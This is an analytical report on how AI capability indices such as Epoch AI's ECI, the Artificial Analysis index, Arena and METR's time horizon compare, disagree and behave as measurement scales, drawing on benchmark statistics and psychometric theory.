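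The conversion can't show which index is rising faster. Each index's own trend defines its year, so every index's frontier advances by an average of one year per year. If an index's tests were so saturated that its best score rose by only one point a year, a one-point gain would count as a full year of progress. The formula also doesn't ensure that a year on one index equals a year on another. On Arena, a year of progress means that the newer model wins about 60 percent of votes against the older one. On the ECI, it means the odds of solving a task grow about threefold on WeirdML and 19-fold on ARC-AGI.

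The conversion is also somewhat circular, because the models in the table helped set the trends. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, is the endpoint of the 21-point trend. The conversion is useful for little beyond judging whether a release's gain was large or small by an index's usual standards.

### Conflicts over which model is better

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came out six days apart in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro is 3.1 points ahead on the ECI, but The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.5 led by 49 points to 48 on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. The indices also differed in early September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra led the ECI, while Claude Fable 5.1 was first or tied with it on Artificial Analysis, depending on the version.

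Both conflicts also appear between Arena's boards. Gemini 3 Pro ranks 24th on the general text board and Claude Opus 4.5 at high effort ranks 47th, but on the board for software and IT prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 is 36th and Gemini 3 Pro is 41st. Claude Fable 5.1 is ninth on the general board and GPT-6 Astra is outside the top 15, but on the software board, GPT-6 Astra is 15th and Claude Fable 5.1 ranks lower. Arena uses the same website and voting method for both boards, so a different mix of requests is enough to reverse the order of two close models.

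The ECI and the Artificial Analysis index rank most pairs of models in the same order. Fourteen models with at least 49 points in lmlearning.cn's copy of the Artificial Analysis index also have an ECI score. They form 84 pairs with different Artificial Analysis scores, and 73 of those pairs are in the same order on the ECI. In five of the other 11 pairs, the ECI scores differ by less than a point. The largest ECI difference among those 11 is 2.7 points, or a little over two months of progress.

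### Different tests and different weights

GPT-5.3 Codex, a model OpenAI built for programming, accounts for four of the 11 conflicts. It ties with Kimi K2.6 at 54 points on the Artificial Analysis index, but on the ECI, GPT-5.3 Codex leads by 5.2 points, or about four and a half months of progress. Some of the gap is probably because the ECI relies heavily on programming and mathematics, whereas programming made up only a quarter of version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index.

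In the comparison, Chinese models have lower ECI scores than other models with the same Artificial Analysis score. This holds at all three scores that more than one model shares (57, 54 and 52). In August, Willison noted that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna on the Artificial Analysis index. On the ECI it is 4.2 points behind. Chinese developers may have prepared more for the kinds of tests that Artificial Analysis uses, or the ECI's benchmarks may include more of what these models do badly, but we can't tell which from the total scores alone.

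The difference is clearer in mathematics. Artificial Analysis runs its mathematics tests separately and leaves them out of version 5.0.1 of its index, while FrontierMath alone supplies four of the ECI's benchmarks. A new model that improved only at mathematics would score higher on the ECI but might score the same on the Artificial Analysis index.

The indices also weight tests differently. Artificial Analysis gives each test a fixed weight, such as 10 or 15 percent, until the next version of its index. Nobody sets weights for the ECI, but some scores still influence it more than others. Near 50 percent, a score on ARC-AGI has about seven times the influence of a score on WeirdML, if the scatter is the same, because ARC-AGI's steeper curve gives a more precise estimate of a model's capability. Once a model reaches 99 percent on ARC-AGI, that influence falls to about one twenty-fifth of its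 earlier level. A saturated test therefore loses most of its influence on the ECI but keeps its full weight in a fixed-weight average.

### Right answers and preferred answers

Grok 4 scored 7.8 points higher than Grok 3 on the ECI, equivalent to nearly seven months of progress, but on Arena's November board it ranks 160th, two places below a preview version of Grok 3. GPT-5.2 scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.1 on the ECI, but at high effort it ranks 108th on Arena, 29 places below its predecessor.

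Claude Opus 4.8 has a higher ECI than Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, yet it is at least 8 points behind both on Arena. Arena measures preference, so a drop like that doesn't mean the newer model is worse at solving problems.

### Effort and tools

The Artificial Analysis table lists five scores for GPT-5.5: 60 at its highest reasoning setting, 59 at high, 57 at medium, 51 at low and 41 without reasoning. The 19-point gap between the top and bottom settings equals almost eleven months of progress on that index. An analyst who compares models at different reasoning settings can easily create or hide a whole generation of apparent improvement.

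Effort matters much less on Arena than on the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Opus 4.7 has 1,501 Arena points at high effort and 1,494 in its plain version, a difference of about five weeks of progress. If developers improve scores by letting their models think longer, the gain will therefore be large on the Artificial Analysis index and small on Arena.

A model name such as "GPT-5.2" can also refer to quite different products. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) lists the chat version of GPT-5.2 as eighth on Arena in April 2026, three places ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning. The high-effort version of GPT-5.2 is now 61 places behind Claude Opus 4.5.

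Differences in tool access cause similar problems. In AA-Briefcase, a model can run code in a closed environment for up to 500 turns. In HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience it has to answer without tools, and WeirdML allows only five attempts. Arena has a separate board for answers that use web search. A model that has improved mainly at using tools should gain most on the Artificial Analysis index, where such tasks carry 60 percent of the weight.

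### Missing and late scores

OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computing power per answer, set several of the ECI's records in 2025 and 2026, but lmlearning.cn's copy of the Artificial Analysis table doesn't include them. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 each came out on the same day as their Pro versions. Between those two dates, ECI scores rose at a rate of 18 points a year for the Pro models and 15 points a year for the standard ones. Part of the difference in measured pace can therefore come from differences in which models were tested.

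Similarly, in November 2026 METR reported a higher trend for Anthropic's own version of the ECI than Anthropic had given in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Globaia, this was mainly because METR's figure included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

Delays in adding models are shorter but can still distort a comparison around a big launch. Arena added GPT-5.5 to its text board four days after release and Claude Opus 4.8 after nine days, but took 22 days to add GPT-5.6 Sol. Other sites rank models almost immediately, using very little data. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) ranked GPT-5.5 sixth of 1,064 entries on its release day, apparently based on one result, 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

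### How much is noise

The ECI's error bars are wide compared with the gain from one release. GPT-5.2's interval runs from 151.7 to 155.1 and GPT-5.5's from 156.4 to 161.5. If the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, the 90 percent interval for the gain is 2.3 to 8.4 points, or two to seven months of progress. The Artificial Analysis index shows a gain of 5.7 months, which is within that range, so the two indices are consistent on GPT-5.5.

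For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation gives a range from a loss of about one month to a gain of nearly four. The 5.1-month gain on the Artificial Analysis index is outside that range, but it would be almost exactly at the upper end if the index's trend were 28 points a year. The disagreement may be real, but one pair of models isn't enough to be confident.

Early scores are less precise. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's data, the uncertainty interval for GPT-5.2 at its highest setting was 9 points wide, compared with 3.4 points for the model's single entry in September.

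### METR's time horizon as an outside comparison

METR's time horizon isn't a composite index, but it offers an outside check on the pace of progress. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

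METR later corrected its calculation, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, so the last figure is probably a little too fast.

A horizon that grows 17-fold in a year and an index that rises by a steady 14 points can reflect the same progress. Suppose the horizon doubles with every 5-point rise in the ECI. As the ECI rises steadily from 140 to 145, 150 and 155, the horizon grows exponentially, from one hour to two, four and eight hours.

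The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes the horizon as roughly an exponential function of a model's total score on METR's tasks. If that is right, a steady rise in the score would automatically produce exponential growth in the horizon. The two measures would conflict only if the logarithm of the horizon curved upwards over time while the ECI rose in a straight line, or the other way round.

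Epoch AI estimates that growth sped up in April 2024 on the ECI and in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. The six-month gap is small given how few models set records in that period, but the estimated speed-up was about twice as large on the ECI.

According to the forum post, however, this agreement may come from a shared flaw in measurement. Researchers design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the tests depend partly on what those models can do. If researchers began in 2024 to build tests that suited the new models' strengths, both measures could speed up even if general capability did not speed up to match.

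The objection is plausible, especially because both measures rely heavily on programming tasks. But WeirdML also consists of programming tasks, and Epoch AI found no acceleration there, so a general bias towards code isn't enough to produce one. METR's result still adds some support to the ECI's, but less than a measure based on quite different work would. Arena could have been such a measure, but its early ratings are too imprecise to date a change in 2024.

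### Rank matters to buyers, pace to forecasters

The indices disagree about whether Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 is better. That matters to a company choosing between them for its own work, but it hardly affects estimates of the pace of progress. If the two models swapped their ECI scores, the frontier would reach the same level six days later.

Two indices can also rank every model in the same order and still show different rates of progress. The invented models A, B and C had the same order by average percentage and by average log-odds, yet progress slowed on one measure and sped up on the other. A high correlation between two indices' rankings is therefore not evidence that the indices show the same growth rate.

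The indices don't always agree even on whether a new model is better than the last. The ECI and version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index agree in all five cases where both have scores (o3 to GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 to 4.8, and Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro). The ECI and Arena agree in only six of eleven steps from one main model to the next (o1 through GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 through 4.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro, and Grok 3 to 4). Three of the five conflicts involve differences too small to trust, but the declines for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena look real.

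The indices agree better on timing, with both showing somewhat faster growth after GPT-5.2. On version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, the frontier rose by about 18 points a year between o3 and GPT-5.2, and by about 24 points a year from then until the end of May 2026. On the ECI, the rate went from 12 to 14 points a year over the same two periods. The exact size of either increase means little because the scores are rounded and there are so few models.

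All three indices then slowed in the summer of 2026, when no model broke the ECI record and the top scores on the other two barely rose. The slowdowns weren't independent, because Claude Fable 5 led each index for at least part of that time and rivals took a while to catch up. The autumn rises on the ECI and Arena are better evidence of a common change of pace, because they came from different models, Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI and the Gemini 4 models on Arena.

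## Whether one number can stand for general capability

A single score per model makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI calculated how closely pairs of benchmarks agree in ranking the models tested on both. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs from the same field, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different fields.

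Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from the choice of models. A 2025 model outscores a 2019 model on almost any test, so benchmarks agree more when the models compared span many years than when they are the same age.

Even if scores on different tests were perfectly correlated, the abilities they measure could grow at different rates. Suppose four successive models score 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent on a programming test and 10, 12, 14 and 16 percent on a planning test. One number per model can reproduce both sets of scores exactly, yet the programming scores rise five times as fast. High correlations can justify ranking models by one score, but the claim that abilities share a single growth rate needs other evidence.

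### What a first component is

Psychologists developed factor analysis after Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between AI models, called the first component. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on.

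If K tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the first component explains this share of the total variance:

```
share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K
```

The share of variance explained by the first principal component depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. It is 20 percent for five unrelated tests and 77 percent for five tests that all correlate with one another at 0.71. With two tests, a share of 50 percent is no evidence of a common factor, because unrelated scores would produce it too. With forty tests, the same share implies an average correlation of about 0.49.

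*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that factor analysis in the strict sense separates the variance that tests share from the variance peculiar to each test. A factor that accounts for 72 percent of the shared variance therefore accounts for less than 72 percent of the total. To decide how many components or factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, in which they repeat the calculation on a table of random numbers of the same size and keep only the components or factors that are larger than chance would produce.

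### How much one component explains

Ruan and colleagues (2024) reduced benchmark scores to a few components and used them to predict how models would do on new tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) applied their method to 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, leaving out one task at a time. The first component always explained at least 73 percent of the variance.

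Other researchers have found a similar pattern in different data. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses results from Artificial Analysis, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) covers frontier models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the data behind the ECI.

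| Source | Data | Share of the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Frontier models, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Kearns | 19 tasks from one benchmark | 72% of shared variance |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 or later, models with at least 8 scores | About half |

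In tests of people, the first component typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variance, according to Krakauer. AI models may look more one-dimensional partly because the samples mix very weak and very strong models. A sample of people ranging from five-year-olds to professors would also have a large first component.

The pattern appears even within a single benchmark. According to *BenchScope* (2026), the first component of SWE-bench Verified explains 50.5 percent of the variance and is almost identical to the share of problems solved. The second explains 3.8 percent and separates code-specialised models from general ones. The remaining components depend on which models are in the sample.

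One score represents some tests much better than others. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), a single factor explains nearly all the differences in scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, but much less on MATH, MuSR (multi-step reasoning) and IFEval (following instructions). Of the six reasoning benchmarks in Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), the same three correlate least with general reasoning. Their correlations are around 0.7, which leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

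BenchMIRT, from the research institute Ai2, fitted several abilities at once to 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions. It found two dominant dimensions, general reasoning and safety. Ten of the 16 benchmarks were safety tests, and Ai2 acknowledges that a different set could produce different dimensions. The benchmarks' labels were not always a good guide to what they measured. BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

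### Size and release date

Scores can rise together because of a common cause, even if the abilities they measure are separate. Newer models are usually better trained, larger models are usually better at everything, and developers train on much of the same internet text.

Krakauer removed the effect of time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysing how far each model scored above or below it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent, and all ten pairs of tests stayed positively correlated. A model that is unusually good for its date at one thing therefore tends to be good for its date at others. This doesn't rule out model size as the cause, since developers release small and large models at the same time.

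After Kearns accounted for model size, measured by the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values), the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He argues that the single large factor in ordinary analyses is mostly a stand-in for size. In his own analysis, which includes size, two large factors account for 41 and 36 percent of the shared variance, instead of one factor accounting for 72 percent.

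But that model also converts scores to log-odds, and the conversion alone, without any information about size, produces nearly the same split (41 and 37 percent). The two factors can be correlated, so a general ability could still underlie both. In *One Capability or Many?*, however, a similar conversion made the first component larger.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On four tests, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among four released since September 2024. He acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline. When he instead added models one by one to a growing sample, the share stayed above 90 percent. The 79 percent that *One Capability or Many?* reports for frontier models is also hard to reconcile with a collapse.

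His other evidence for specialisation is that most correlations between the five tests turn negative once he removes the first component. Some of this would be expected even without specialisation. If five tests have nearly equal weights in that component, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, which pushes the average correlation to around −0.25. He measured −0.24. The two correlations that stayed clearly positive are more informative. One is between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and the other is between school arithmetic and programming.

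### Claudiness

In Epoch AI's data, the second component was only slightly larger than chance would produce. It gives positive weight to tests of practical computer work, such as OSWorld and The Agent Company, and negative weight to two vision tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

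Anthropic had concentrated on programming and work with tools, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. That result bears on why the first component is so large. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers must work on each ability separately, and all scores rise because customers want models that can do everything.

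Both worlds would produce a large first component. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though such training might also help with other tasks.

In a deep world, growth in the ECI should carry over to tasks that nobody tests, but in a contingent world it carries over only to tasks where developers pay for improvement, and it lasts only as long as they can keep paying.

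### Tests and training shape each other

Developers train models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure, and benchmark designers choose tasks on which current models score differently. If both groups concentrate on programming, an index will gain programming tests while models are improving fastest at programming. The index's growth will then reflect these shared priorities as well as any general improvement.

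One reply is that abilities developed for a test can still be real. A model trained to fix software bugs can fix them, which is something customers want. The concern is how far the improvement extends beyond the training tasks.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data and checking whether the scores still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Tests that the best models fail also attract more attention, so the published evidence could make models seem to generalise less well than they do.

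Ho and colleagues found a gap between tests that developers had reported on and other tests. The gap could be due to chance, but Epoch AI mentions some evidence that open-weight models are tuned to benchmarks more aggressively than closed ones. This difference in tuning would distort comparisons between developers more than the frontier's growth rate, since closed models have set the recent records.

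### A version with four abilities

In August 2026, outside researchers extended the ECI from one ability to four. They wanted to put people on the same scale as AI models, but most people solve nearly all ARC-AGI puzzles and do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the reverse, and a single scale cannot fit both patterns.

In their version, each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has four positive loadings, a₁ to a₄, which state how much each ability counts, as well as a difficulty d and a score g that guessing would produce:

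```
expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(d − a₁θ₁ − a₂θ₂ − a₃θ₃ − a₄θ₄))
```

Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a formula in which a test requires all the abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

Only 6 percent of the possible scores exist, about six per test-taker, so many combinations of abilities and loadings fit the data equally well. Two added assumptions narrow them down. The first requires experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. The second is that each new model in a family is probably better than the last, with a larger expected improvement if more time has passed between them.

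| Ability | Tests that define it best | Frontier in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP (hazardous science), GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
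| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, ARC (AI2), BoolQ | Unknown, for lack of recent scores |

Frontier progress showed no sign of slowing on the first three abilities, and growth in agentic capabilities seemed to be speeding up. Each ability is measured in its own unit, so the fit can't show whether agentic capabilities are growing faster than scientific ones. The fourth ability has no usable growth rate because the tests that define it most clearly have no results for models released after mid-2024.

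Assuming four abilities instead of one predicted left-out scores far better, by about 1,000 points on a logarithmic measure of accuracy, with a standard error of 33. Only about 50 of the scores came from people, so most of the improvement probably comes from the AI models' scores. A single score can therefore rank models fairly well but still lose a lot of information about what each one can do.

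The exact abilities are less certain. Without the two assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of abilities. With them, all ten runs produced the same abilities, but four runs placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently on agentic capabilities. In those four runs, nine models from 2022 and 2023 moved up and nine small models from 2023 and 2024 moved down. Both placements fit the scores equally well.

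The frontier stayed in the same position, but its distance from those early models changed. How much agentic capabilities have grown over the long run therefore depends on which solution is right. The estimates also have some growth built in because they assume that new releases improve with time, whereas the ECI does not use release dates.

### Separate scores for programming and mathematics

An index can report a general score alongside scores for particular fields. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) formalizes this with one general trait, several field-specific abilities and a method for sharing information between fields.

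Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a simpler approach, which keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculates a model's capability from its results in one field. The model needs at least two results in that field. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but worse in other fields. There are separate scores for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity score uses 34 extra benchmarks.

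These scores fit the Claudiness result, although the two share much of their data. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most Claude generations score above their general ECI in software engineering and below it in mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within a point of their general ECI.

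Epoch AI warns against using the field scores to find out whether programming is improving faster than mathematics, because the method makes all of them rise at the general pace over the long run.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the log-odds of the frontier's score rise by 2.8 a year on a mathematics test and by 1.4 on a programming test, while the general index rises by 14 points. The general fit gives the mathematics test a slope of 0.2 and the programming test a slope of 0.1. Dividing each test's yearly gain by its slope gives 14 points for both, even though the gain on the mathematics test was twice as large. A steep slope can therefore mean either that a test's tasks are all about equally hard or that developers are making fast progress in that field, and the fit alone isn't enough to determine which.

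The scores can still show a sudden jump, or one company's models overtaking others in a field. Changes of pace within separately fitted indices also suggest that abilities don't all follow the same path. In Epoch AI's acceleration report, the mathematics index sped up but the WeirdML index did not.

### Abilities that the tests miss

Factor analysis works from differences between models' scores, so it can't find an ability that no test measures, or one at which all the models are about equally good. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) calls the number of such hidden abilities the "dimension gap". A large first component is no evidence that the gap is small.

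Learning from experience is one likely example. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with practice, and reported that they struggle. Physical work, such as the household tasks for robots in the Stanford report, is another.

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, which is meant to capture a broad ability and not every skill. It warns that a highly specialised model can score low and still be very capable in its field. The comparison is a reasonable defence of using the index to rank general-purpose models, but a weaker defence of using it to measure growth, because an ability missing from the tests could be growing much more slowly than those included.

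Suppose, on some common scale, programming ability rises by 20 points a year and learning from experience by 5. An index that gives every test equal weight would rise as follows:

| Programming tests | Tests of learning from experience | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 17 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 |

If the mix gradually shifted from the bottom row to the middle one, the index would speed up from 12.5 to 17 points a year even though neither ability was improving any faster. On the ECI, the two anchors fix the rise between June 2024 and August 2025 at 20 points whatever the mix, but the choice of tests still affects how fast the frontier appears to move before and after that period. The shift from older question-and-answer tests to tests of programming and tool use may therefore have contributed to the acceleration Epoch AI measured.

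## Whether a point means the same at every level of a scale

On the ECI, the frontier rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. These nearly equal rates mean steady progress only if a point represents the same improvement at 160 as at 140. Ranking models by their scores doesn't require that assumption.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve what they express. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, the numbers give only an order, which squaring them all would preserve. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero and the unit are conventions. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one value twice another. According to *Statistics and Theory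 of Measurement* (1996), Stevens argued for using only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate change of scale.

Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, so the rise from 10 to 20 °C equals the rise from 20 to 30 °C. Both rises are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C. The rise from 10 to 20 °C is 100 percent in Celsius, 36 percent in Fahrenheit (from 50 to 68) and 3.5 percent in kelvins. Only the last percentage has a physical meaning, because zero kelvins is the lowest possible temperature.

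The type of an AI measure depends on what someone wants it to measure:

| Measure | What it measures directly | Scale type for that purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores in the Stanford AI Index | Share of tasks solved | Ratio |
| Artificial Analysis index | A weighted mix of shares and a converted rating | Interval, in points of the company's own formula |
| Arena rating | Logarithm of the odds of winning votes | Interval, if the voting formula holds |
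| ECI | Ability in a fitted formula | Interval, if the formula is right |
| METR's time horizon | Human working time | Ratio |

Unless someone shows otherwise, all five are at best ordinal measures of general capability. A model that solves 40 percent of a mathematics test has solved twice as many problems as one that solves 20 percent, but it isn't necessarily twice as good at mathematics.

### Why percentage growth means nothing on the ECI

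GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7, an increase of 7.8 percent. If Epoch AI had set its two anchors at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same test results would give the models scores of 50 and 61.7, an increase of 23 percent.

The ratio between two gains doesn't depend on the choice of anchors. GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 is 59 percent of GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with either pair, just as a rise of 10 °C is still half a rise of 20 °C when both are converted to Fahrenheit.

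Arena ratings have no true zero either, but they can be converted into a quantity that has one. If R is a model's rating, 10^(R/400) is its strength in the Bradley–Terry model. A strength of zero would mean losing every vote, and doubling a model's strength doubles its odds against any opponent. When the leader's rating rises 70 points in a year, the leader's strength grows by about 50 percent. This percentage is meaningful, but only as a description of votes.

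### Steady growth on one scale, acceleration on another

If the ECI is only ordinal, any scale that keeps the models in the same order is as good as the original. Here are two such scales, both of which leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

```
stretched score = 110 + 20 × 2^((ECI − 130) / 20)
squeezed score  = 130 + 20 × log2(1 + (ECI − 130) / 20)
```

On the stretched scale, each block of 20 ECI points counts for twice as much as the block below it. The squeezed scale does roughly the opposite and works for any ECI above 110. The table applies both scales to four record-setting models from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

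| Model | Release | ECI | Stretched | Squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 135.2 | 138.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 143.2 | 145.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 157.7 | 153.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 171.6 | 157.8 |

The growth rates in points a year are:

| Period | ECI | Stretched | Squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|
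| o1-mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.6 | 14.7 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.2 Pro | 14.9 | 20.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 15.0 | 28.3 | 8.9 |

The growth rate is steady on the ECI, nearly doubles on the stretched scale and falls by about a third on the squeezed one. The benchmark scores can't show which scale is right if the curves can change too, because someone could redraw each benchmark's curve to suit the stretched scale and still predict exactly the same scores.

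### What stays the same on every scale

Any transformation that preserves order also preserves which model led on a given date, how long it led, and when another model overtook it. These facts are enough for some questions about pace, such as how long Chinese developers take to catch up:

| Leading model | Release | First Chinese model above it | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | July 2025 | 7 months |
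| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7 months |

The delay has stayed between seven and nine months, and stretching the scale cannot change it, but errors in the scores could. For example, GLM-5.1 is less than a point above GPT-5, so a small error could reverse their order, although Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 by a slightly larger margin two weeks later.

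Speeds are also comparable when two groups of models cover the same part of the scale. If one group goes from 140 to 150 in less time than another, it is faster on any scale that puts the models in the same order. Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models with earlier ones doesn't meet this condition, because its non-reasoning records run from 126.2 to 137.6 and its reasoning records from 136.6 to 162.5, an overlap of only one point. The finding that progress sped up therefore depends on a point below 137 representing about as much progress as a point above it.

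Points don't have to mean exactly the same at every level for the acceleration to show. Measured from the first to the last model in each group, reasoning models progressed 2.5 times as fast as the other group on the ECI, and still 1.4 times as fast on the squeezed scale. A moderate distortion could therefore account for much of the acceleration, but only a stronger one could account for all of it.

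### The case for equal intervals

On the ECI, the same gain in points always changes the log-odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount, which isn't true of the stretched and squeezed scales. With the slopes that Epoch AI gives, a five-point gain multiplies the odds by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI, whether a model goes from 140 to 145 or from 155 to 160. This makes the ECI more convenient for predicting test results. The rule is also an empirical claim, which test results could contradict.

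Some psychometricians claim that the Rasch model, a form of item response theory in which every question has the same slope, measures ability in equal steps. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer present it as a special case of a theory that derives equal steps from the way two factors, here ability and difficulty, combine.

Suppose model A scores 60 percent on an easy test, and a better model B scores 60 percent on a hard one. The step from A to B exactly offsets the added difficulty. If B scores 80 percent on the easy test and model C scores 80 percent on the hard one, the step from B to C offsets the same added difficulty, so the two steps are equal. This comparison doesn't assume an S-shaped curve. But the steps must also be equal when measured with other pairs of tests, or the result is an accident of the tests chosen.

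*Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* describes the Rasch model as necessary and sufficient for turning ordinal counts into linear measures. Even if that is right, it doesn't apply to the ECI, because the ECI's benchmarks have different slopes. A model at an ECI of 140 is expected to score lower on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, but a model at 150 is expected to score higher. The gap in difficulty between the two tests therefore changes with ability, so it can't serve as a fixed unit for measuring ability.

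Epoch AI could build an index using only benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, but it would have to discard a lot of data. Domingue (2012), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, found that forcing the Rasch model onto certain unsuitable data squeezes the estimates together at lower abilities, although the effects were small in two simulations of how schools use test results. Domingue (2014), in an article with the same title, explains that the conditions of conjoint measurement can be used to test for equal intervals, but that errors in the responses make those conditions hard to verify. The test would be even harder to apply to the ECI, because most models on it have scores on only a minority of its benchmarks.

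Even if the Rasch model fit the test results perfectly, strength could be measured on either of two scales. The model can state the odds of success as a person's strength divided by a question's difficulty, or the log-odds as the logarithm of strength minus the logarithm of difficulty. Both versions make the same predictions. Linear growth in the logarithm of strength is exponential growth in strength, so we can't tell from the test results alone whether progress is linear or exponential.

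### The psychometric objection

The main objection is that the equal intervals come from the curve Epoch AI chose. On a logistic curve, raising a score from 80 to 90 percent takes exactly twice the gain in ability that raising it from 50 to 60 does. On a straight line, both take the same gain. Ho and colleagues found that the two shapes fit their data about equally well.

Data can sometimes show which curve fits better. Chess organisations replaced the normal curve in their ratings with a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. But the two curves differ most at the extremes, and AI benchmark scores near 0 and 100 percent are too noisy for a similar comparison.

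The shape of an AI benchmark's curve also depends partly on which tasks the designers pick. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of a 20-point jump on FrontierMath, which had 300 problems. The jump could come from a general improvement in mathematics or from one new skill that is enough to solve 60 similar problems. The ECI lets each benchmark have its own difficulty and slope but assumes that their curves otherwise have the same shape. Without that assumption, the scores determine only a ranking.

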